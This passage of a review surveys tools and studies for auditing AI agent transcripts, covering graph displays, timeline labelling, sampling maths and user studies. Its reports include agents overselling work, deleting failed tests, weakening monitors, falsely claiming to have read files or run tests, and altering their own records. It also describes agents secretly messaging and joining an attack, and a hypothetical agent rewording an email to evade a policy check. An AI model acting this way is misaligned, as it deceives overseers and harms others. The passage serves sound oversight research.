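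3. *Evidence Nodes.* A language model, which Kim and colleagues call the tracer, groups closely related records. A command and its output, for example, become one node. Files, tables, plots and other objects become artifact nodes, which the tracer identifies from the text of commands and their output.
4. *Workflow Nodes.* The tracer groups the Evidence Nodes into phases that set the context, plan, inspect, execute, validate or make a claim.
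5. *Edges.* The tracer adds links of six types between the nodes.

The first of LEDGER's two case studies provides examples of all six. Codex, running GPT-5.5, had to clean a file of hourly air-quality readings, calculate the average for each hour of the day, and report when each pollutant peaked.

| Edge | Example from the air-quality task |
|---|---|
| *frames* | The user's request sets the context for the plan |
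| *uses* | The analysis script takes the data file as input |
| *produces* | Running the script creates a table of hourly averages |
| *informs* | Inspecting the file shapes the plan for cleaning it |
| *checked_by* | A later command previews the table to check it |
| *supports* | The table justifies the claim about the daily peak |

Only the copied transcript and the Trace Records come from fixed rules, so a *supports* edge shows only that the tracer judged one thing to be grounds for another.

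Suppose a reviewer doubts the hour that the report gives for one pollutant's peak. The claim links back to the report, the table of hourly averages and the plot, which link back to the script run that created them. Further back are an earlier run, which failed because it needed an optional software package that was not installed, and the changes that fixed the problem. Before that come the first version of the script, the cleaning plan and the commands that inspected the data file. The reviewer can open the recorded text or file at each step.

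The reviewer still has to check whether the script handled missing readings correctly. The air-quality file records a missing reading as −200. Suppose a tenth of the readings for one hour are missing and the rest average 100. A script that treats −200 as a real reading would compute an average of 70 for that hour, and could then report the wrong peak hour. The graph might have the same *supports* edge either way, because the table would still be the source of the claim. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to open the script and the table of missing values, which the graph places next to the results.

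In the second case study, Codex added a function to NetworkX, an established Python library for working with graphs. The function had to find a shortest path that visits given nodes in a given order. The agent looked at how existing functions handle missing nodes only after its first version had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again.

The finished code contains one function, and the agent reports one passing run in its final message. LEDGER shows the original design and the later fix as separate phases, each with its own test, so a reviewer can see that the first test checked the visit order and the later one checked the safeguard. The reviewer can also see that the agent read the nearby code before deciding where to put the function.

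Gaps in the graph are harder to interpret, because a result with no *checked_by* edge may have gone unchecked, or the tracer may have failed to record the check. LEDGER's interface shows a log of the tracer's own model calls and errors, which helps a reviewer tell the two apart. Kim and colleagues want future versions to mark which parts of the graph a model inferred and to highlight unsupported claims. They have not yet measured whether LEDGER builds the same graph from the same session twice. If it does not, two reviewers could follow different paths back from one claim. The case studies are demonstrations by the developers, so they do not show whether other reviewers would find mistakes faster or more often with LEDGER.

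### Who builds the graph?

Three other tools differ in what counts as a node and who connects the nodes. *AgentGraph* (Wu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns logs into a graph of agents, tasks and tools. *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the work of scientific agents as it happens. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on agents that repair software bugs.

| Tool | What becomes a node | Who builds the graph | How the developers evaluated it |
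|---|---|---|---|
| LEDGER | Actions and artifacts, then phases of work | Fixed rules extract the records, and a language model builds the rest | Two case studies |
| AgentGraph | Agents, tasks, tools, inputs, outputs and people | A language model, using a fixed list of types | A demonstration, with no user study |
| Graph of Trace | Completed subtasks | The working agent reports its subtasks, and a second model writes and links the nodes | Five experts, seven cases |
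| TraceView | The thought, action and result in each step | A program splits up the log, and people label the links | A survey of five researchers |

AgentGraph cuts a long log into overlapping sections. A language model extracts a small graph from each section, and a program merges the small graphs and removes duplicates. The links include *consumed by*, *uses*, *produces* and *delivers to*, so the payment run might show the email agent producing a message and delivering it to the customer. Each node and link points to the numbered log lines that justify it. As with linked summaries of a knowledge graph, these references help a reader find items the log doesn't support, but not events the graph leaves out. Removing duplicates could also hide the retry from an auditor if the software treated the two drafts of the email as one task.

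The model in AgentGraph also flags possible failures, such as planning errors and made-up content, and suggests fixes. Because a model assigns these flags, a reviewer should treat them as leads to follow up.

*AgentSeer* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, instead uses a parser with fixed rules to turn recorded operations into two graphs. One shows the actions in time order, and the other shows the agents, tools and memory stores involved. The parser should produce the same graphs from the same log every time, which nobody has yet shown for LEDGER's tracer. But AgentSeer's graphs have no links showing whether a table supports a claim, which would be hard to judge with a simple rule.

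Graph of Trace relies on the working agent to report what it has done by calling a tool after each subtask. A second model, the monitor, turns each report into a node and decides which earlier nodes the new node depends on. A program then rejects incorrectly formatted nodes, links to nonexistent nodes, and links that would form a loop. The graph can only grow, so later reports cannot rewrite earlier ones.

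Five experts used Graph of Trace to follow an agent through seven research tasks, mostly on brain recordings. They judged 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 links to be correct. These figures cover only what was in the graph, so they don't account for any steps it left out. The experts also rated the display's usability on a five-point scale, averaging 4.29 with the graph and 2.51 with only the dialogue, logs and code.

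The largest graph, with 23 nodes and 32 links, scored below the averages, with only 2 for usability and 2 for ease of understanding. Another graph, with 21 nodes, scored 4 and 5, so size alone does not explain the difference. Several of the ratings without the graph are fractions, and one is 0.8, below the scale's minimum of 1. The comparison with raw logs is therefore only weak evidence for the display.

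Gao and colleagues describe some errors that would matter in an audit. The monitor sometimes failed to connect a final report to all the experiments behind it. After a long run, it sometimes attached a new line of work to the end of the previous one, so independent experiments looked like a sequence. A reviewer could then wrongly conclude that a mistake in the first experiment had affected the second.

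TraceView splits each step of a repair into a thought, an action and a result, and proposes links between pairs of these for a person to label. If a test fails and the agent uses the failure to plan a fix, the link from the result to the next thought is labeled "Informative". If the agent draws the wrong conclusion, the label is "Misinterpretation". Other labels mark repetition, contradiction and feedback that had no influence. A reviewer can filter the graph by groups of these labels and open the text behind any node.

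Labelling by hand avoids relying on a second model but takes a lot of work. Sajadi and colleagues cite an earlier project in which two researchers labelled about 14,000 pairs from 120 runs, or about 117 per run, and the initial labelling took months. TraceView proposes links only within a step or between neighbouring steps, so if an agent reads an important file at step 3 and relies on it at step 20, the graph has no direct link between those steps.

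The five researchers who tried TraceView found it more efficient than raw logs, with a median rating of 5 out of 5. The median rating for being able to interpret the graph without guessing was 4, but one person gave 1. They wanted short summaries on the nodes instead of codes such as T0 and A0, and some found the diagonal links confusing. The survey measured opinions of the interface but not how many faults people found by using it.

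For the payment run, the most important difference between these tools is whether they would show the blocked draft. LEDGER and TraceView work from the log, so their source records would include the draft and the policy check if these were logged. Graph of Trace works from the agent's reports, and its instructions tell the agent not to report planning or debugging. An agent could follow those instructions and report only the email it sent. An auditor looking for attempts to get round a rule should therefore start from records that the agent did not write or select.

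## How can reviewers follow many agents or thousands of runs?

Displays of a single run help only once a reviewer has picked the run and has time to read it. But a reviewer may face a run with dozens of sub-agents, or thousands of runs with no sign of which ones matter. Software then has to go through most of the material and flag the parts worth checking, so the reviewer also has to judge how well it did this.

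### One timeline for many agents

Transect, the open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lines up what it extracts from a run on one shared axis.

1. It numbers the agent's outputs in order, and each output counts as one turn. Positions on the axis show order, so two neighbouring turns may be a second or an hour apart.
2. Fixed rules pull out facts that the log already records, such as token use, messages from the human operator, and the points at which the system compressed the agent's context to free up space.
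3. A language model labels what the agent was doing, choosing from a list of activities that the analyst wrote beforehand.
4. The report stacks these layers above one another and links each label and event to the turns it came from.

Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on a machine-learning research run by an agent using Claude Opus 4.7. Working from a brief drawn from an unpublished paper, the agent was asked to invent a way to detect harmful changes in a model's input data, test the method and write up the result for a conference. The main agent produced 580 outputs and started sub-agents 79 times. The sub-agents accounted for 89% of the run's roughly 13 million tokens.

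Viewed side by side, the layers show that the run began with a long stretch of setting up tools and permissions, during which the operator sent many messages. Building and testing fill the middle, and the end alternates between writing and self-review. Transect can also divide token use by activity. By its measure of new work, which includes some of the text that agents read, the run used 14.5 million tokens, including 7.8 million for self-review, 2.9 million for writing, and about 22,000 for coming up with solutions.

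Other layers trace work from one agent to another. The sub-agents cooperated largely through shared files, so the team added a rule that matches each file read with an earlier write by a different agent or session. The rule produced 922 records, two thirds of them in the manuscript folder. A reviewer can select a section's draft and see which agents wrote to it and which opened it afterwards.

The reasons for these accesses are much harder to recover. Fixed rules assigned a purpose to 150 records and a language model assigned one to 214. The other 558, about 61%, were unclear. In one of the clearer cases, a sub-agent was told to fix nine problems that a reviewer sub-agent had raised, and it opened the file containing that review. The record doesn't show which of the nine it fixed, so someone still has to compare the later edits with the list. The rule also missed some shell commands and direct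 messages, so two agents with no line between them may still have exchanged work.

Some of Transect's defaults could mislead an auditor. It labels each sub-agent by its instructions, so a sub-agent told to survey the literature still appears under literature even if it spent its time debugging. An experimental setting adds a summary of what the sub-agent did. When a task has several attempts and the analyst doesn't pick one, Transect opens the earliest successful attempt, which is a poor choice for someone investigating failures.

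### When five labels agree

Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the 580 outputs five times. All five labels matched for 474 outputs (about 82%), and the agreement rate was almost the same with a second set of categories. A grey strip under the timeline darkens wherever the labels differed, so reviewers can treat those turns with more caution.

This agreement measures how stable the labels are. If the model misreads a definition the same way every time, all five labels are wrong and the strip stays pale. In the bank's payment run, for example, a model might label the second email "drafting" all five times. An auditor might call the email an attempt to get round the policy check, but the model would need to know the bank's policy to consider that.

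In this case, the same model did the work and the labelling, so it could have missed the same things in both. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. Transect can use several different models instead, but they may share errors too. Pilditch and colleagues did not compare the labels with ones that people assigned independently, which is necessary to find out how often the labels are right.

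Transect's reports also include a warning when average agreement over repeated labels is above 95% or below 80%. Very high agreement can be harmless, but it may also mean that the model is labeling by a category's name and ignoring its definition. Analysts can use the package to test this by replacing the names with neutral codes and running the labels again.

Comparing model labels with human labels gives a rough idea of how much the two can differ. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a check of coding-test tasks that AI agents had flagged as possibly broken. The human reviewers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, and the humans were more likely to call a task broken. The reviewers could see the agents' analysis or transcripts, so the overlap might have been lower without them.

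A missing label is even weaker evidence. Only two of the 580 outputs in the research run are labelled "Hypothesising", and none is labelled "Analysis design". These counts could understate how often the agent had ideas of its own, because each output received a single main label. If the agent mostly wrote code in an output but also proposed a new approach, that output would count as engineering. The labels also covered only the main agent, so they leave out any ideas the sub-agents had. In both "Hypothesising" outputs, the main agent handed the theoretical work to a sub-agent.

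The conclusion may still be right. The researchers who originally ran the evaluation had observed that agents produced thorough negative findings instead of new ideas, which fits the low token count for solutions. Before relying on the conclusion, an auditor would need to read a sample of outputs with other labels, along with the sub-agents' transcripts, to look for hypotheses that the labels missed.

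### How many runs would someone have to read?

Reading runs at random needs no labels at all, and it works well for common behaviour. Let *p* be the share of runs that contain some behaviour. The chance that one random run is free of it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent runs all are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.95 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small.

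| How common the behaviour is | Chance of seeing it in 100 random runs | Random runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 run in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 1% | 29,956 |

If the bank's agent rewords a blocked email in one run in 1,000, a reviewer who reads 100 runs will probably see nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the reviewer would have to read 2,995 runs, which at 30 pages a run is almost 90,000 pages.

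These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises the behaviour whenever it appears. A reviewer who notices only half the cases is in effect looking for something half as common, and needs to read 5,990 runs. The formula also requires the runs to be independent. Ten attempts at each of 300 tasks give less information than 3,000 different tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to go wrong in the same way. Finally, the formula applies to a rate in a large stream of runs. If a batch of 1,000 contains exactly one bad run, a reviewer has to read 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

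Reading a random sample of runs also lets a reviewer put an upper limit on how often an unseen behaviour occurs. If 299 random runs contain no case of a behaviour, its true rate is probably below 1%. Runs picked because they looked suspicious can't support such a limit, however many there are.

### Searching and classifying transcripts

Reviewers looking for rare behaviour need help choosing which transcripts to read. Inspect Scout, which UK AISI built with the company Meridian Labs, runs programs called scanners over a collection of transcripts. A scanner can be a text search, such as one for the error "command not found", or a question put to a language model. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* says the tool can handle thousands of transcripts in parallel. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an earlier UK AISI project at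 this scale, which looked for faults in 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long.

Dubois and colleagues describe an agent that did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges. The researchers wanted to know whether it was refusing to try, so they first searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others that used different words. They then asked a language model to sort the transcripts into four groups, from no refusal to complete refusal. On the first small batches, the model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so they rewrote the instructions.

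A model using these groups matched a researcher's labels on 99% of 400 examples. Refusal is easy to detect, though, because agents usually say that they are refusing. The team also used this comparison to improve the definition of an indirect refusal and then tested the new definition on the same examples, so the second comparison doesn't show how well the scanner would do on new transcripts. Dubois and colleagues say it is still an open question how much scanner results vary between repeats and how quickly they get worse as transcripts grow longer.

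Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. If the behaviour occurs in one run in 1,000, there will be about ten false alarms for each real case. This may be acceptable, since reading 11 runs is far less work than reading 1,000. But a chart that presented the number of flags as the number of incidents would give a figure about 11 times too high.

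Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, does similar work and also helps users compare groups of runs. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) examines why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on a test of command-line tasks. The team compared failed runs of one model with successful runs of the other on the same task. In under an hour, they found that the newer model had run out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%, under a time limit that the instructions never mentioned.

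On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer model scored 7 points higher. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because excluding tasks with timeouts also removes many of the newer model's failures. Rerunning both models with more time would be a better test. Nobody could have found the pattern by reading one transcript, since a single timeout looks like bad luck.

Random and targeted reading work best together. For targeted reading, Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successful runs with surprisingly few steps, which may have used a shortcut, and at runs that ended close to a limit. They also advise reading some runs that the scanner did not flag. The formula above applies to those runs too. If 299 random unflagged runs are clean, the scanner is probably missing the behaviour in fewer than 1% of unflagged runs, which could still be nearly 1,000 runs in a collection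 of 100,000.

### Misbehaviour in 8,600 coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used this kind of classification to estimate how often coding agents mislead their users or weaken checks on their work. The 8,600 sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of real sessions from open-source developers, and from the coding work of Transluce's own staff.

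The study covered two behaviours. "Overselling" means making work sound more complete or better tested than it is. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. "Monitor evasion" means weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as deploying unreviewed code.

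| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions | 0.1% of 3,627 |

A rate of 1.9% means about 95 sessions in SWE-chat. A reviewer picking sessions at random would have to read 157 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, and most reviewers who read 20 would find none.

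The figures depend on the rubric, the written instructions that the judging model followed. Claude Fable drafted each rubric from a short description and human-annotated transcripts, and the team reviewed it and rewrote parts by hand. They tried especially hard to avoid wrongly labeling sessions as severe. That is sensible at these rates, because if 2% of sessions were truly severe and the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about a third of its flags would be false. But a judge that flags only clear cases will miss some of the others, so the true rates could be higher.

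The two collections differed in their developers, projects and mix of models, so the gap between them does not show that some agents behave better than others. Zhang gives results by model but says that comparisons between models are unreliable, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

### Making the analysis itself reviewable

Reviewers increasingly ask coding agents to do this kind of analysis, which gives them another agent run to check. The agent may drop half the data because of a bug or choose only striking examples, and neither mistake will necessarily be visible in its final report. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) presents a way to inspect the analysis before and after it runs.

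The agent writes a short script, which Docent turns into a plan with two kinds of steps. A query step selects or groups data with a database query and shows both the query and the resulting table. A reading step sends each row of that table to a language model with a fixed prompt, and the model's answers cite passages in the transcript. Reading steps run only after the user approves them, so a reviewer can correct the method first.

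In the demonstration, Claude Code wrote a plan to look for cheating on SWE-rebench, which tests agents on recent software problems. The query step selected 200 successful runs, and in the reading step GPT-5.5 scored each for suspiciousness from 1 to 10. This took about 15 minutes. A reviewer can see from the query that failed runs were left out, so the results don't cover agents that tried to cheat and failed. The reviewer can't tell from the plan whether GPT-5.5's scores are right. Users can also let the coding agent approve its own plans, which removes the check before the run, but the steps are still recorded.

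Reading an agent's steps can also reveal when it falsely claims to have done work. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents. In two thirds of runs, the agent never opened some of the files. In about four fifths of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents that made this false claim missed planted faults almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. Agents with sub-agents covered more files but still gave misleading reports.

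An agent that reviews transcripts could skip some in the same way. In a reading step, a program inserts the full text of each run into the prompt, so the agent can't skip a run, though the model may still overlook something in the middle of a long text. When an agent chooses what to open, the reviewer should compare its log with the list of transcripts rather than rely on its summary.

### Reading the records of 1,200 agents

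An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how much reviewers can do with these methods. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave one another messages, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers reconstructed what happened. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

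They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. METR says that nothing removed was important to the conclusions, except where the account notes otherwise.

The material consisted of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from where the agents left messages. Many entries were fragments of files, and together the entries amounted to more than 70,000 messages and files. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

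The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of free credits. They searched the whole set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack or trying to warn a human. For every stretch of transcript, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. The three investigators read many of the messages and some parts of the transcripts, mostly parts the AI agents had pointed out.

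A random sample of messages exposed the largest gap in the evidence, which the investigators could not have measured by reading the transcripts they had. OpenAI had chosen the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but the writers of only three were in the transcripts. OpenAI later found three more, and its own larger check suggested that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity.

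OpenAI then ran a simple text search for the name of the message store and supplied the 1,196 transcripts it found, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages and found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind six more. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts wrote well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone is also consistent with a figure just under 95%, but either way the set of transcripts was close to complete.

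The team also had to reconstruct the timeline, because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. They looked for places where the time appeared in a transcript, such as in a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between. When they hid known times and tried to predict them, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. METR points out that this test over-represents stretches with many known times. The hourly charts are probably sound, but the order of two actions a few minutes apart may be wrong.

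The most serious limitation METR describes is its dependence on AI analysis. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the output from several sweeps. One agent left out a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for deception missed that some agents had altered parts of their own records, and a later sweep designed to find such alterations found at least 96 cases.

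GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its first account of one malicious code submission did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators asked another AI agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh. About 5% of the agents under investigation ran on Sol, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators on purpose.

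An AI agent sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work, but it often confused messages about altering transcripts with messages about tricking the scoring system. The investigators merged these two groups in one chart so that it would not look more precise than it was.

METR believes a competent person with enough time would have made fewer mistakes than the AI agents did, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without them. Its total of roughly 1,200 agents is easier for others to check than its estimate that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The total rests mainly on a text search that anyone with the data could repeat, while the estimate comes from a model's labels.

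## Do these displays help people find an agent's mistakes?

Redesigned displays have helped people check an agent's work faster and left them more confident in their verdicts. But in two experiments on whether people catch a web agent's wrong answers, neither redesign clearly improved accuracy.

### What a fair test has to measure

Comprehension, speed, confidence and error detection are separate results, and a display can improve some without the others. A reviewer at the bank who opens the refused payment to Harbour Metals in a new display may correctly explain how the agent got from the company to the sanctions list, finish in two minutes instead of five, and feel sure of the verdict, yet never notice that there are two Martin Kellers. ReTrace helped people summarise a model's reasoning but did not help them judge its answers.

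Researchers need two scores to measure how well people detect errors. If half the runs in a test contain an error, a reviewer can be right half the time by approving everything or by rejecting everything. The test therefore needs runs with known errors, to count how many errors people catch, and correct runs, to count false alarms.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. They often disagreed with a wrong rating without changing their own. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so a test's results depend on whether it measures what reviewers notice or what they then do.

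### Three studies of one web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The system's existing display shows the agent's plan, each action with an explanation, and summaries of groups of actions. Many actions link to a screenshot.

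In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan or take over the browser. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Attempts that ended with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 10 of 12 |

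In the aquarium task, the agent's most common mistake was estimating the youth price when it could not find it, which happened in six attempts. Three of the participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the one failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, although the browser showed two. Participants found the step list long and repetitive, and several checked it only when the final answer seemed odd.

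The second study tested three types of shorter summaries of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. A "citation" version described the answer in text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could still see the full step list. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

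| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People were worst at spotting wrong answers with the flowchart, the closest of the three summaries to the node-link diagrams in other audit tools. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow, but an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still misread a page. Participants used each summary on different tasks, however, so task difficulty may explain some of the gap. With the specification, some participants felt lost without the sequence of events, and they went back to the full step list more often than with the other two summaries.

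For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the step list. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it unknown, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the highlighted evidence. The researchers wrote these annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick.

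Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with a copy of the existing display and four with the redesign. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

| Measure | Existing display | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
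| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The accuracy figures amount to 35 correct verdicts out of 48 with the existing display and 37 with the redesign. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They wrongly rejected two right answers with the existing display and none with the redesign, which accounts for the whole difference. So the redesign did not help this group catch more errors, and the people who missed errors were more confident.

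With 12 participants, the other effects are uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on caught errors includes zero, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks reassured people. They also note that many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Others checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. One participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have.

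### HANSEL: live evidence pages

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tried to make checking more active. They first examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only a quarter of the steps mattered for verifying the answer. The rest included scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages an answer is based on, then reopens them as live web pages with the agent's searches and filters still in place. If the agent looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong location in a red box and correct it on the page.

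Fourteen people from a university each checked eight answers, four of which were wrong. Eight of the participants had never used an AI tool's agent mode. Participants alternated between HANSEL and an ordinary chat display with source links, and both displays included the agent's step-by-step record. Participants had to submit the right answer, so spotting an error without correcting it did not count.

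| Measure | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for correct submissions | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct submissions overall | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct submissions when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

People saved about 22% of their time and reported significantly less effort, and the time saving was also statistically significant. Accuracy did not change significantly. When the agent's answer was wrong, 19 of 28 submissions were correct, up from 17. Participants' confidence rose significantly, and Zhang and colleagues noticed that some checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions.

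People saved much of the time by staying inside the tool. In half of the correct HANSEL trials, they never opened an outside browser, compared with two of 42 trials with the ordinary display. Staying inside the tool is safe only if HANSEL has chosen the right pages. Its model found 86% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence, and 80% of the pages it chose were among them. The model is also instructed to leave out plans that the agent abandoned. This suits someone checking the price of a flat, but an auditor looking for a blocked email and its reworded replacement needs that kind of material. However, when an agent answers from memory, HANSEL has no pages to show, so the lack of evidence is obvious.

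### Planted errors in reasoning and code

Researchers have more control over what there is to find when they plant errors than when they rely on the mistakes an agent happens to make in web tasks. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats, including a plain chain of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of subproblems. They kept 27 problems that the model solved correctly in every format, so that a wrong final answer could not distinguish one format from the others. They then put one error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, into each of 42 traces and left others intact.

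The 50 participants preferred the formats with plans and subproblems, but they detected and located errors better in the plain chain of steps. With the formats they preferred, they also raised more false alarms on correct traces and showed high trust but little willingness to check. Testing only faulty traces would have missed the false alarms, and choosing a format by preference alone would have led to the wrong choice. However, people using InteractiveKG's editable graph found more faulty reasoning than people reading text, so structure doesn't always make errors harder to find.

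*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that people often failed to fix a coding agent's mistakes when the code passed its checks, though the study did not compare displays. Thirty-six people completed Python tasks with an agent that gave them correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a "silent" defect that passed them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

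In one task, the code had to total a customer's charges, and it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got towards a check of that kind:

| Stage | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
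| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two in different ways. The largest loss came at the second stage, where people were active but checked nothing in particular, for instance by asking the same agent to review its own code. Highlighting evidence helps mainly at the later stages. A display might help more by listing the requirements nobody has tested yet, though this experiment didn't include such a display.

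### How developers review agents at work

In everyday work, few people read the full record of what an agent did. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Most did not deliberately read the agent's reasoning while it worked. Afterwards they spot-checked files, "eyeballed" summaries, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and treated the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done. Some simply trusted the agent when it used a programming library they didn't know.

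One developer, however, read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing what the code did. The interviewees also tended to give agents small tasks, for which a quick look is more defensible. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so these habits may not be typical. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another interview study, objected that close supervision turns the user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

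Records of real sessions show that some of these shortcuts are risky. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans, action logs and final reports in the 5,851 sessions of SWE-chat. Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps, so a plan is a poor substitute for the log. Their final reports referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. But the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. A reviewer who compares the report with the plan may therefore find that they match even when the log would show that the agent did something else.

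An agent's claim that tests passed can also be false. In one case, an agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained only text searches of the test files and no test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not give a reliable rate for such false claims, because the language model that judged the claims agreed poorly with a human check.

Developers seem to be aware of the weakness. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 agent users, who doubted agents' summaries and wanted to see the agents' actions. The team built VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as an interactive trace, and reports that people understood runs and diagnosed errors better with it than with ordinary logs. That is encouraging for debugging, but auditors often start without knowing of any failure.

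### Overreliance and its remedies

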